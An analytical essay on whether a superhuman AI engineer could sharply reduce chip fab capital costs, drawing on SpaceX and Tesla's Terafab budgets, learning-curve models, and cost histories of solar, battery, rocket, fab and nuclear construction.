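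The plan soon grew. In May, SpaceX gave public notice of a plant in Grimes County, about 70 miles from Houston, that would cost $55 billion initially and up to $119 billion with further phases, according to Manufacturing Dive (2026). SpaceX sought a property tax reduction, and in June the county's commissioners voted 4–1 to create a reinvestment zone for the project. They had not yet voted on the tax reduction itself, according to *SpaceX wins Texas county approval for Terafab reinvestment zone* (Stanciuc, 2026).

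Then, in August, SpaceX and Tesla announced a first phase costing only $16.8 billion. The finished campus would have more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. It would make logic chips and memory, then package and test them on the same site. Chipmakers usually do these jobs in separate plants.

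None of these announcements gave a wafer capacity. The table shows how much 2 nm capacity each budget would buy at IBS's price of $560,000 per monthly wafer start.

| Date in 2026 | Budget | What it covered | Monthly wafer starts at 2 nm prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | $20–25 billion | The project as first planned in Austin | 36,000–45,000 |
| May | $55 billion | Initial spending in Grimes County | 98,000 |
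| May | Up to $119 billion | All phases in Grimes County | 213,000 |
| August | $16.8 billion | First phase in Grimes County | 30,000 |

The real numbers would probably be lower, because the site will also need equipment for memory and packaging. Terafab plans to use Intel's 14A process, which is a newer generation than 2 nm and may well cost more per wafer start.

Most of the increase from $25 billion to $119 billion probably reflects a larger project rather than a higher cost for the same factory, because the site changed and the plan gained extra phases. ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026) reports that the later figure of $16.8 billion covers only the first phase and that an expansion could cost far more. News.at's *Musks Mega-Fabrik* (2026) still gave a total of up to $119 billion that month, so the drop doesn't show that Musk's engineers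 found a cheaper way to build.

The first phase's $16.8 billion also can't pay for the whole project, because spread over 100 million square feet it comes to $168 per square foot, including the machines. Bernstein's analysts estimated that Terafab's goal of making a terawatt of computing capacity a year would take up to $5 trillion, 42 times the largest budget in the notice, $119 billion. That budget would be enough only if SpaceX cut costs drastically, and it seems much more likely that it covers only a small part of the goal.

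### Terafab at the end of 2026

By December SpaceX had filed construction permits and broken ground, and the first phase was still budgeted at just over $16.8 billion (Graves, 2026, *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*). Musk is aiming for volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028 but puts "big error bars" on the date (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*). That would be less than two years after the groundbreaking, while American fabs typically take 38 months from permits and design to the first wafers.

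A smaller research fab in Austin is supposed to come first. Tesla had ordered equipment for it by July (Chen, 2026, *Tesla confirms equipment orders for TeraFab, targets in-house chip production*). Around August, Peddie expected it to make small batches of Tesla's AI5 chip by late 2026 or early 2027 (*Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab*). But in October Musk gave May or June 2027 as the target for a first working test chip. Chipmakers normally use such chips to refine a process before making products with it, so the schedule seems to have slipped by several months.

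So far Terafab has brought less of its supply chain in-house than its publicity suggests. It will license the 14A process from Intel, and Musk's team will build and run the plant, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). According to the same report, Terafab is ordering machines from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV scanners, Musk didn't answer directly but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up their deliveries.

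Making logic, memory and packages on one site could save Musk's companies the profit they now pay to chipmakers such as TSMC. That would make their chips cheaper but not the fab, because TSMC's profit isn't part of a fab's capital cost. To reduce the capital cost, Terafab would have to avoid paying the machine makers' profit margins, but it still buys from them. Musk's promise to redesign slow machines could eventually change this, but he hasn't announced any such machine.

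The plans for Terafab also still seem to include a clean room. In October Musk rejected rumours that TSMC would take over the plant and suggested that TSMC might rent clean-room space there instead (Shilov, 2026, *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*).

Terafab could still provide good evidence once its output is known. At IBS's prices, the $16.8 billion for the first phase should buy about 30,000 wafer starts a month. If the plant reaches 60,000 for the same money, with competitive chips and a similar yield, Musk's engineers will have roughly halved the capital cost per wafer start. A tenfold reduction would require 300,000 a month.

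## Moving down the learning curve faster

Cutting a fab's capital cost tenfold probably requires machines that are much cheaper to produce. Machines usually get cheaper as their makers gain experience. A superhuman engineer might learn more from each machine, and so need only a few fabs to reach a cost that human engineers would reach after hundreds.

### Wright's law

The idea comes from aircraft factories. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that each time the total number of aircraft built had doubled, the next one took 20% fewer hours of work, according to Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*. Researchers later found the same pattern across whole industries. Wright's law gives the unit cost *c* as

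*c* ∝ *y*^(−*α*)

where *y* is cumulative output and *α* measures how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of *y* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*α*), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−*α*). An *α* of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%, which McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, describe as typical.

Each doubling of cumulative output takes twice as many units as the one before, so large cost reductions need enormous increases in output. At a 20% learning rate, cutting cost tenfold takes 10.3 doublings, or about 1,300 times the initial cumulative output.

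| Learning rate | Output for half the cost | Output for a tenth | Output for a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96 times | 3.8 million times | 14 trillion times |
| 20% | 8.6 times | 1,300 times | 1.6 million times |
| 30% | 3.8 times | 88 times | 7,700 times |

The result depends heavily on how much experience the builder starts with. Bernstein's analysts thought Terafab might need up to 358 fabs. If the first of these were the first fab anyone had ever built, then at a 20% learning rate the last would cost 15% as much as the first, and the average a little over a fifth as much. But Exyte alone has worked on nearly 300 fabs. If those count as experience, another 358 would double that experience only 1.1 times, and the last fab would cost 78% of today's price.

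A radically new kind of fab would start near the beginning of its learning curve, where cumulative production doubles quickly. However, Ouassou and colleagues warn that costs generally follow the curve only after a technology reaches the market, and may even rise before then.

Wright also counted hours of labour, not total cost. If robots already make labour nearly free, cutting the hours per machine saves the builder little. The builder needs the other costs to fall with experience too.

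### How trial and error produces the curve

McNerney and colleagues set out to explain why costs follow this kind of curve, and what determines *α*. They built on earlier work by Muth, whose model covers a product with a single part. Engineers propose new designs at random and keep one only if it is cheaper than the best so far. If every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average cost after *t* attempts is

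*c* = 1 ÷ (1 + *t*)

After nine attempts, the cost averages a tenth of its starting value, and after 99 it averages a hundredth. Each success halves the remaining cost on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls because fewer cheaper designs remain.

Auerswald and colleagues extended the idea to products whose parts affect each other, and McNerney and colleagues simplified that model until they could solve it mathematically. A part can be a physical component or a step in a process. Each attempt at an improvement has four steps:

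1. Pick one part at random.
2. Find all the parts whose costs depend on it, including the part itself. In the simplest version there are always *d* of them.
3. Draw a new cost at random for every part in this cluster.
4. Keep the changes if the cluster as a whole gets cheaper, and otherwise go back to the old versions.

In a fab, the chosen part might be an etching step, and the cluster might include the deposition before it and the cleaning after it. A cheaper etch doesn't help if it adds more to the cost of cleaning than it saves.

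The difficulty of improving a single part is *γ*. When costs are already low, the chance that a randomly chosen new version costs less than *c* is proportional to *c*^*γ*. A high *γ* means that very cheap versions are rare. For a cluster of *d* parts to get cheaper, the new costs have to be low together, so the chance of success is proportional to *c*^(*γd*). Each success then cuts the cost by some fraction of what is left, which gives

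d*c*/d*t* ≈ −*K* × *c*^(*γd* + 1)

where *K* is a constant. After enough attempts, the solution approaches

*c* ∝ *t*^(−1/(*γd*))

If the number of attempts grows in proportion to output, this has the same form as Wright's law, with *α* = 1/(*γd*). Suppose *γ* is 1 and *d* is 3. Once the cost has halved, an attempt is an eighth as likely to succeed as before, so the next halving takes eight times as many attempts in total. The learning rate is then 21%, close to the typical value.

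The number of parts doesn't affect *α*. A product with more parts takes longer to reach its full rate of improvement, but it eventually improves just as fast as one with fewer parts and the same *γ* and *d*. By this account, a process with 2,000 steps doesn't necessarily improve slowly. The number of steps that have to change together matters more than the total.

### Parts that hold up the rest

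Real parts differ in how many others they affect. A part can get cheaper when an engineer picks it directly, or when an engineer picks another part that affects it. Its long-run progress depends on the easiest of these routes, meaning the smallest cluster through which it can improve. The slowest part then limits the whole product. McNerney and colleagues define the design complexity, *d**, as the size of the smallest such cluster for the slowest part:

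*d** = the largest value, over all parts, of the smallest cluster that includes the part

and the general result is *α* = 1/(*γd**).

In one simulation, the slowest part to improve could do so only through a cluster of four parts, while the next slowest could improve through a cluster of two. The slowest part came to dominate the total cost. It rarely got cheaper, but when it did, the whole product's cost dropped sharply. In another simulation, four parts shared the slowest rate of improvement, and costs fell much more smoothly because the four rarely got stuck at the same time.

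The mirrors of an EUV scanner could be this kind of bottleneck. A cheaper coating might work best at a different wavelength, which would require a new light source and resist. If every route to a much cheaper mirror required changing this many parts together, mirrors would take up a growing share of the scanner's cost as everything else got cheaper. But a cheaper way to polish the same mirror might not affect any other part, which would make the mirror's cost much easier to reduce.

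### What a better engineer could change

Under the model, a superhuman engineer might cut costs faster by making more attempts for each unit built, making better attempts, or using a design whose parts depend less on each other.

If the engineer makes *k* times as many attempts per unit, cost becomes

*c* ∝ (*ky*)^(−*α*) = *k*^(−*α*) × *y*^(−*α*)

At a 20% learning rate, ten times as many attempts multiply the cost by 10^(−0.32), or 0.48. This is a one-time drop of about half, after which the cost still falls by 20% each time the number of attempts doubles. A grade B builder that could find an etching recipe in a tenth of the trials would cut the cost by roughly half in this way if every other kind of improvement sped up equally.

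To cut cost tenfold in this way, the engineer would have to learn 1,300 times as much from each unit. That seems impossible with physical trials but less so with simulated ones. Lam Research could run about 8,000 etching simulations for the price of one real trial. Those simulations weren't accurate enough to replace real trials one for one, and most of a machine's cost has nothing to do with etching recipes. But where a simulator is reliable, the number of attempts depends little on how many machines are built.

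The learning curve itself would become steeper if attempts per unit kept rising with output. If attempts per unit doubled every time cumulative output doubled, total attempts would quadruple, and a 20% learning rate would become 36%.

Better attempts often have the same effect as more attempts. An engineer who can rule out nine of every ten bad ideas without trying them gets a one-time tenfold gain. The learning curve gets steeper only if the engineer's advantage grows as further improvements get harder to find, which the model represents as a lower *γ*. With *d** at 3, reducing *γ* from 1 to 0.5 would raise the learning rate from 21% to 37%.

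The etching game is mild evidence against this, because the expert's advantage over the algorithms disappeared close to the target. A superhuman engineer with a much better theory of plasma might keep its advantage longer, but nobody has tested that.

Reducing the dependence between parts has a larger effect, which grows with experience. The table shows the fall in cost for three values of *d**, with *γ* at 1.

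| Increase in attempts | *d** = 3 | *d** = 2 | *d** = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2 times cheaper | 3.2 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper |
| 100 times | 4.6 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper |
| 1,000 times | 10 times cheaper | 32 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper |

Fabs already spend money to make steps less dependent on each other. For example, they polish wafers flat so that bumps left by earlier layers interfere less with the next lithography step. A superhuman designer could look for more such buffers, or give machines sensors that let them correct for variations in the wafers they receive. But buffers add equipment. Suppose a design with a *d** of 1 initially costs three times as much as one with a *d** of 3. It becomes cheaper only after the total number of attempts has grown 5.2-fold, and a builder that wants a single fab might never make that many.

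A good engineer may also be able to lower the effective complexity without changing the product. In the model, anyone who changes one part has to accept random new costs for all the parts it affects. Real engineers can often work out how the affected parts need to change and keep most of what already works. The better they can predict these effects, the more they can treat a cluster of three parts as three separate problems.

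Past cost data can't show how much untangling the design would help, because a 20% learning rate implies only that *γd** is about 3. Untangling would help enormously if *γ* is 1 and *d** is 3, but if *γ* is 3 and *d** is already 1, there is nothing to untangle and each part is simply hard to improve. It is also hard to measure *d** directly. McNerney and colleagues note that its value depends on whether engineers map a product's dependencies between whole systems, such as fuel and electrics, or between individual parts. Nobody seems to have published such a map for a whole fab.

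### One shift or a steeper slope

In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a reader argued that a superintelligence should need fewer doublings of production to halve costs, because it would learn faster and need fewer experiments. One of the post's authors replied that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each unit, but that this would shift the curve only once and leave its slope the same as for humans.

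By one estimate, the first doubling of production under a superintelligence would be worth a twentyfold increase in experience. That is right only if the AI can also learn ten times as much from the records of past production. If it learns more only from new units, the doubling adds ten times the old experience, bringing the total to eleven times what it was. At a 20% learning rate, the cost would then drop to 46% of its old level, compared with 80% under human engineers. Good records of old experiments and failures could therefore be quite valuable to an AI that took over an existing industry.

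The reader then asked about ten-year-olds running a robot factory. If ability only shifts the learning curve, the children should eventually match Tesla's costs after making enough robots, which seems absurd. The author agreed that they would probably get stuck at a very high cost or never make a working robot. Human engineers might also get stuck, at some lower cost, while a superintelligence kept reducing costs. The author saw this as one curve with different stopping points, not as a difference in slope.

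The author argued against a permanently steeper slope mainly because it would make the gap in learning grow without limit. Suppose humans have an *α* of 0.32, the AI has 0.64, and both pay the same for their first unit. The humans need 100 units to match the AI's cost after ten, and a million to match its cost after 1,000. So the AI learns ten times as much per unit over its first ten units, and 1,000 times as much over its first 1,000. The author saw no reason why this ratio should keep rising.

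The reader replied that very large ratios occur whenever someone gets a thing right the first time. Modern engineers can calculate how strong a rope bridge must be, while people without physics might have needed a thousand failed bridges to find a good design. The author accepted that better methods of developing technology might give a superintelligence an advantage of 10,000 to one. It might gain this advantage all at once or gradually, in which case its learning curve would look steeper for a long time.

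Under McNerney's model, the ratio could keep rising. If *γ* is 1 and both designs start at the same cost, a design with a *d** of 1 reaches in 1,000 attempts the cost that a more tangled design, with a *d** of 3, reaches in a billion. The gap grows because the difficulty of finding improvements rises much faster for the tangled design. But humans could copy the untangled design and get the same slope, so a lasting difference also requires the AI to keep understanding interactions that humans can't.

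For the cost of a fab, the size of the advantage probably matters more than its form. A builder that wants one tenfold reduction isn't affected by the slope of the curve after a thousand more doublings. At a 20% learning rate, a single 10,000-fold gain would cut costs about 19-fold if it applied to the whole fab, while a tenfold gain would only halve them. Forethought's forecasts don't settle which gain is more realistic, because the post assumes AI as able as top humans but no better, as one of its authors explains in another comment.

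### What researchers have measured

Forethought's post collects estimates of how many times production must double to halve costs in various sectors. The estimates below come from Nagy and colleagues' *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). If *h* doublings halve the cost, the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−1/*h*), and cutting the cost tenfold takes 10^*h* times the output.

| Sector | Doublings to halve cost | Learning rate | Output for a tenth of the cost |
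|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | 10–320 times |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | 100–100,000 times |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | 100–10 billion times |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | 10–10 billion times |

A fab contains something from most of these sectors, so the table is consistent with almost any forecast. Ten times the output would cut the cost of fab equipment tenfold at the learning rate of the best hardware, but no realistic amount of production would do so at the rate of the slowest chemical products.

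Forethought also lists a figure of just 0.2 doublings for Moore's law, the trend towards more transistors on a chip. Taken literally, 15% more experience would halve the cost. But the figure comes from different research, which measured experience as cumulative research spending instead of units produced. It also describes chip capability rather than the cost of fabs. Capital cost per monthly wafer start rose between the 5 nm and 2 nm nodes, even as each wafer carried more transistors.

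The uncertainty in a single technology's learning rate can be almost as wide as the range between sectors. Ouassou and colleagues reviewed published learning rates for energy technologies and found that the uncertainty is often as large as the rate itself. They cite a study by Schoots and colleagues that put the learning rate for the investment cost of electrolysis, which makes hydrogen from water, at 18% ± 13%. A tenfold fall in that cost would take about 74 times the cumulative output at 31%, the top of the range, and more than 30 trillion times at 5%, the bottom.

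### Whether experience causes the fall

A learning curve alone doesn't show that making more units lowers the cost. Lower prices also attract buyers, so falling costs may instead cause output to rise.

Progress over time can look like learning from production too. Suppose output doubles every two years while costs fall 20% every two years for some unrelated reason. A researcher who plots one against the other will find a perfect 20% learning rate. Now suppose an AI compresses ten doublings of production into one year. Costs would fall by about 89% if experience drives the decline, but by only about 11% if time does.

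Nagy and colleagues tested several such rules on the histories of 62 technologies, and Wright's law forecast costs best. But a rule that costs fall at a steady rate over time did nearly as well, because production in most of these industries had grown exponentially. We therefore can't learn much from their data about how costs would respond to a sudden surge in production, which is what an AI building its own industry would attempt.

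The Second World War provides a better test, because governments ordered weapons to win the war, not because weapons had become cheap. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attributed the wartime fall in costs about equally to experience and to a trend over time that didn't depend on production. If half of a 20% learning rate also came from such a trend, experience alone would cut costs by 10.6% per doubling. A tenfold fall would then take 1.6 million times the output instead of 1,300 times.

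Fabs aren't much like wartime factories, so the even split may not apply to them. But the split is still a good reason to doubt any plan that relies on mass production alone to lower costs.

### Research without production

Part of what looks like experience is really research. Companies tend to spend more on research as their sales grow, and a curve based only on output credits production with the results. Ouassou and colleagues describe a model that separates the two:

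*c* = *c*₀ × (*y*/*y*₀)^(−*a*) × (*r*/*r*₀)^(−*b*)

Here *r* is research spending, *a* measures learning from production and *b* measures learning from research. The zeros mark the starting values. If research and output always grow together, a forecaster can ignore the distinction between the two kinds of learning. The distinction matters when one grows much faster than the other, and AI could make research grow very fast.

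Suppose research and production always doubled together in the past, and costs fell by 20% each time, with research and production each contributing half of the fall. A thousandfold increase in research would then cut costs about threefold without building any more machines. An AI that could do engineering research very cheaply might choose more research over building more fabs. So a superhuman engineer would not necessarily be worse off if mass production explains less of the historical fall in costs than Wright's law implies.

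The calculation assumes that research can increase a thousandfold without many more physical experiments. But developing a new chamber or mirror still requires prototypes, which cost money. Few studies estimate the two effects separately, because the data are hard to get, so the equal split is only an illustration.

Savings from building larger factories can also inflate a learning rate. For the capital cost of making hydrogen from natural gas, Rubin and colleagues found a learning rate of 27%, while Schoots and colleagues found 11% ± 6% after adjusting for the savings from larger plants. Ouassou and colleagues caution that the two studies also measured different things, so the adjustment can't explain the whole gap. But a builder that makes many small plants shouldn't expect savings that came from making each plant bigger.

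### Learning inside the first fab

The costs of different parts of a fab will fall at different rates, and the parts whose costs fall slowly will gradually make up more of the total. Ouassou and colleagues give an example from a model of fuel-cell-like electrolysers by Böhm and colleagues. One component, with a learning rate of 18%, initially made up 51% of a cell's cost. After production had grown a thousandfold, its share was down to 24%, and the learning rate of the whole cell had fallen because more of the remaining cost was in parts with lower learning rates.

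If a fab's machines get 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative output, but the building, which is a fifth of the initial cost, never gets cheaper, cumulative output would have to grow 21-fold to halve the fab's total cost. It would have to grow only 8.6-fold if the building got cheaper at the same rate.

Builders also gain experience faster with machines that a fab needs in larger numbers. Intel counts 1,200 production machines in a typical fab. If a builder made all of them itself, in 100 types with 12 of each, the twelfth machine of each type would cost 45% as much as the first at a 20% learning rate. A fab with 50,000 wafer starts a month and 20 EUV layers needs only seven EUV scanners, so the seventh would still cost 53% as much as the first. If the fab needed a thousand identical vacuum pumps, the last pump would cost 11% as much as the first.

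The first fab could therefore benefit from a lot of earlier learning, but mainly in its more ordinary parts, because a builder makes the most precise machines least often. Even if the builder learned ten times as much from each scanner, the seventh would still cost about a quarter as much as the first, which might be extremely expensive.

This favours designs that use many small, identical machines. If a builder could replace the seven scanners with 700 small printers, the 700th printer would cost 12% as much as the first. The printers would be cheaper overall than the scanners if the first one cost no more than a hundredth as much as the first scanner and worked a hundredth as fast. Today's alternatives are far from this. Engineers have not yet built a multi-beam electron machine that takes five minutes per wafer, which would be about a twentieth of a scanner's speed. But a superhuman engineer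 who wanted a cheap fab might do better to develop such a machine than a cheaper copy of ASML's, because each small machine built would be a chance to improve the next.

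## Factories that became cheaper and factories that did not

Most published learning rates describe the price of a product, not the cost of the factory that makes it, and the two can move in opposite directions. Fabs have become hundreds of times more expensive since the early 1970s, while transistors have become vastly cheaper. Solar factories, by contrast, have become several times cheaper per watt of panels they can make in a year.

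### Solar factories

Powell, Fu and colleagues (2015) added up the cost of every machine and building needed to make silicon solar panels in the United States. The capacity to make one watt of panels a year cost $0.68 if the factory bought its purified silicon (polysilicon) and $1.01 if it made its own. A factory that made its own polysilicon and produced 2 gigawatts (GW) of panels a year would therefore have cost about $2 billion.

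In *The Capital Intensity of Photovoltaics Manufacturing*, Basore (2015) doubted that capital costs would fall quickly, because the industry already had most of the benefits of scale and further savings needed innovation on a massive scale, which is slow. In Basore's baseline scenario, capital costs stayed about the same, and solar manufacturing peaked within a few years and then shrank.

Instead, the production lines listed in *Future challenges for photovoltaic manufacturing at the terawatt level* (Verlinden, 2020) cost less than a fifth of the 2015 total. Newer prices come from *中国光伏产业发展路线图* (刘, 江 and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese solar industry association's annual roadmap. It gives the cost of polysilicon and ingot plants per tonne of silicon, so the last column of the table converts these costs using the roadmap's figures for silicon use and cell efficiency, at 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

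| Cost per GW of yearly capacity | 2015, US, with buildings | 2020, production lines | 2024, China, mostly equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | $330 million | $64 million | $20 million |
| Ingots and wafers | $250 million | $49 million | $14 million |
| Cells | $300 million | $57 million | $20 million |
| Panel assembly | $130 million | $12 million | $7 million |
| Total | $1,010 million | $182 million | $61 million |

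The apparent 17-fold fall is too large, because the first column includes buildings and the last mostly doesn't. A better comparison is the budget for a whole Chinese factory. JinkoSolar planned to spend about 56 billion yuan on a complex that could turn polysilicon into 56 GW of panels a year. That is 1 yuan per watt, or about $0.14, compared with Powell and colleagues' $0.68, so the total cost had fallen almost fivefold in less than ten years. PVTIME's *56GW! P1 of Jinko Solar’s Integrated PV Production Base Operational in China* (2024) reports that the first phase began operating in March 2024.

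At the roadmap's prices, the machines for such a complex would cost about $0.04 per watt, less than a third of JinkoSolar's budget. The rest presumably went on land, buildings, utilities and perhaps working capital, which now make up most of the cost because the machines have become so cheap.

### Why they became cheaper

Verlinden reports that the cost of solar manufacturing equipment fell by about 18% a year for ten years, a sevenfold reduction overall. Faster machines explain a lot of this. Some went from processing 1,000 wafers an hour to more than 10,000, so a factory needed far fewer machines. Wafers also became larger, and the share of sunlight that a typical panel turned into electricity rose from 14% in 2010 to between 19% and 20% in 2020, which would by itself have cut the capital cost per watt by more than a quarter.

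Chinese equipment makers contributed too. Verlinden credits strong competition between suppliers and a supply chain that had settled on one standard product. By 2024, according to 刘 and colleagues, factories in China could buy from domestic companies nearly all the machines for making the latest type of cell and all the machines for assembling panels.

A factory's cost also depends on its location. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Advancing Clean Technology Manufacturing* (2024) that solar, wind and battery factories typically cost 70% to 130% more per unit of capacity in the United States and Europe than in China. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report Has Good News on Manufacturing Clean Energy Technologies* quotes the agency as saying that labour, materials and construction are the likely reasons. If moving a factory from the United States to China halves its cost, other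 improvements must account for the remaining reduction of about 2.4 times.

But the gap between the two countries may have been smaller in 2015. Powell and colleagues thought a polysilicon plant cost only a quarter less in China. If the same discount applied to the rest of the factory, the cost within China fell from $0.51 to $0.14 per watt, or 3.6-fold. Low wages can't explain that part of the fall, because Chinese wages rose over the same period.

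American solar factories hardly became cheaper. The South Korean company Qcells expected to spend around $2.5 billion in Georgia on 3.3 GW of capacity from ingots to panels, according to pv magazine's *US solar factories* (2024). That is $0.76 per watt, which is slightly more than in 2015, without adjusting for inflation, and over five times JinkoSolar's figure. The Georgia factory is much smaller than JinkoSolar's, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The Indian research institute CEEW gives small scale as one reason why Indian cell makers' capital costs are 109% higher than their Chinese competitors'. It also cites limited access to subsidised infrastructure, so Chinese budgets may leave out some costs that governments paid.

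### Battery plants

There is less evidence on battery plants, but their capital cost seems to have fallen less. The consultancy Thunder Said Energy calculates that a 10% return on the cost of a plant adds $8 to $12 to each kilowatt-hour of cells. This implies a capital cost of $80 million to $120 million per gigawatt-hour (GWh) of yearly capacity. According to the IEA, companies invested $110 billion in battery factories in 2023 and added nearly 780 GWh of capacity. That works out to a somewhat higher $141 million per GWh, although much of the money was for plants that would open later.

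Battery plants seem to have become cheaper, judging by company budgets. In 2014 Tesla announced a Nevada plant that would make 35 GWh of cells a year and cost up to $5 billion, or $143 million per GWh. In 2022 the Chinese battery maker CATL announced a 100 GWh plant in Hungary for €7.34 billion, about $75 million per GWh. By the IEA's ratios, a similar plant in China would have cost $33 million to $44 million per GWh. So the cost roughly halved in eight years between the two Western sites, and in China it was perhaps a quarter to a third of Tesla's figure. Tesla's budget also covered assembling cells into packs, so the true fall was probably smaller.

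Larger plants and cheaper Chinese equipment probably both helped, but two budgets aren't enough to tell how much each contributed. Wages matter more to the cost of running a plant than to the cost of building it. Thunder Said Energy counts about 70 employees per GWh, whose wages add $6 to the cost of each kilowatt-hour at Western rates but only $1 to $2 at Chinese rates. Robots could save most of that without making the plant cheaper to build.

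### What SpaceX's rockets show

SpaceX is the usual example of a company that made something drastically cheaper by redesigning it and building most of the parts itself. In 2011 NASA used a model based on past projects to estimate what developing the Falcon 9 rocket would have cost: about $4 billion under NASA's traditional approach and $1.7 billion under a more commercial one. SpaceX had spent about $300 million, plus $90 million on the smaller rocket that preceded it. Falcon 9 first flew eight years after the company was founded.

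Launches became cheaper too. Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, calculated in 2018 that the price of reaching orbit averaged about $18,500 per kilogram from 1970 to 2000, compared with about $2,700 on Falcon 9. Low wages can't explain this sevenfold fall, since SpaceX built the rockets in California. Redesign and integration mattered more. SpaceX put nine copies of one engine on the first stage and used a version of the same engine on the second, which gave it practice at making engines. Later it began landing and reusing the first stage.

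The SpaceX precedent concerns a product rather than a factory, and rocket reuse has no obvious equivalent in a fab, which already uses its machines for years. The development cost is more relevant, because NASA used a model to estimate it in much the way people estimate fab costs by multiplying today's prices, and the estimate was ten times too high. But governments often paid SpaceX's competitors for whatever they spent, while makers of fab equipment sell to demanding commercial customers and so may have less waste to remove.

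### Why fabs became more expensive

A fab cost about $4 million in the early 1970s and roughly $14 billion by 2015, according to Quartz. This fits Rock's law, which holds that the cost doubles about every four years. Inflation accounts for part of the rise. Potter puts the cost of the early fabs at about $31 million in 2024 dollars, so a modern fab, at $10 billion to $20 billion, is about 320 to 650 times as expensive.

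Over a slightly longer period, transistors became several hundred million times cheaper. In Potter's example, the transistors in a 1954 radio cost about $29 each in 2024 dollars, while those in a modern processor cost less than a ten-millionth of a dollar each. Fabs cost more now because chips are much harder to make. Early chips needed five to ten reticles and dozens of process steps, while the most advanced may need 80 or more reticles and thousands of steps.

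So Rock's law doesn't show that engineers failed to make fabs cheaper, because they may have made each task much cheaper while taking on far more difficult ones. To find out, we have to compare costs over time for the same product.

### The same chip, ten years later

The 28 nm node is a good test because it was new around 2011 and companies are still building fabs for it. The table uses the companies' announced budgets and capacities.

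| Fab | Year announced | Budget | Wafer starts per month | Cost per monthly wafer start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taichung | 2010 | $9.3 billion | 100,000 | $93,000 |
| TSMC, Nanjing (expansion) | 2021 | $2.9 billion | 40,000 | $72,000 |
| SMIC, Shanghai | 2021 | $8.9 billion | 100,000 | $89,000 |
| TSMC and partners, Kumamoto | 2022 | $8.6 billion | 55,000 | $156,000 |
| TSMC and partners, Dresden | 2023 | $11 billion | 40,000 | $275,000 |

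The Taichung and Shanghai fabs are the best comparison because both were large new projects in Asia. The cost per wafer start fell only 4% in 11 years, or roughly a quarter after inflation. Nanjing was cheaper, but TSMC was expanding an existing site there. The fabs in Japan and Germany cost much more, partly because they also make chips at the more demanding 16 nm and 12 nm nodes.

These budgets are rough, the fabs don't make exactly the same mix of chips, and Taichung was meant for more than one node. Even so, the budgets are hard to reconcile with a collapse in cost. Old kinds of chips are cheap partly because many of the fabs that make them use machines that are already paid for, but a new fab for them would not be cheap.

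Solar production lines, by contrast, became much cheaper when the product stayed the same. In 2020 Verlinden gave the price of a line for PERC cells, then the standard type, as $56.8 million per GW. By 2024 a PERC line in China cost 124 million yuan per GW, or about $17 million. The price had fallen by a factor of 3.3 in four years, although hardly anyone was still building PERC lines by then.

The difference may exist because a 28 nm fab needs precision that stays expensive, but companies have also had little reason to look for cheaper methods. Equipment makers earn the most from the newest nodes, and a chipmaker that needs more 28 nm capacity can often buy used machines. McNerney's model predicts slow progress when engineers make few attempts, even if improvements wouldn't be hard to find. The flat cost of 28 nm fabs is therefore only weak evidence that a better engineer couldn't lower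 it.

### Nuclear plants

Nuclear power is the best-known case of an industry whose construction costs rose with experience. In the United States, reactors completed in the 1980s cost several times as much per kilowatt of capacity, adjusted for inflation, as those ordered in the late 1960s. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024, cost about $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. Together they have 2.2 GW of capacity, so they cost almost $16,000 per kilowatt.

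Eash-Gates, Trancik and colleagues found in 2020 that later American nuclear plants of a standard design cost more than the first ones. Over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from costs outside the reactor hardware, such as engineering and supervising workers. At recent plants, workers got as little as one-thirteenth as much done per hour as the industry had expected. Stricter safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of the containment building.

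Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found in 2016 that the cost of building nuclear plants had fallen by about half in South Korea, which kept building similar reactors with the same few companies. The technology itself can't explain why costs fell there but rose elsewhere. Nor can it explain why fab buildings cost twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan.

### Repetition and precision

Costs fell most where builders repeated a standard design many times and could buy the machines from competing suppliers. Builders of solar factories in China did both. Korean reactor builders repeated a standard design but lacked competing suppliers, and their costs fell more slowly. American reactor builders changed designs and workforces too often to benefit much from experience. Chipmakers repeat a design within a node, but then move on to a harder node, and they buy their most important machine from a single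 company.

Solar cells are also much easier to manufacture than chips, even though both are made from silicon wafers. According to 刘 and colleagues, the finest metal lines on a solar cell are about 22.5 micrometres wide, and printers place them to within 6.5 micrometres. An EUV scanner aligns a chip's layers several thousand times more accurately. A flaw that would ruin a chip may only slightly reduce a solar cell's output.

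By the roadmap's figures, the machines in a solar cell factory cost about $5 for each square metre of silicon they can process in a year. By the same measure, the machines in a $28 billion chip fab with 50,000 wafer starts a month cost about $530,000, roughly 100,000 times as much. So handling, heating and coating silicon doesn't have to be expensive. Most of the difference comes from the number of steps in a fab and the accuracy each step needs.

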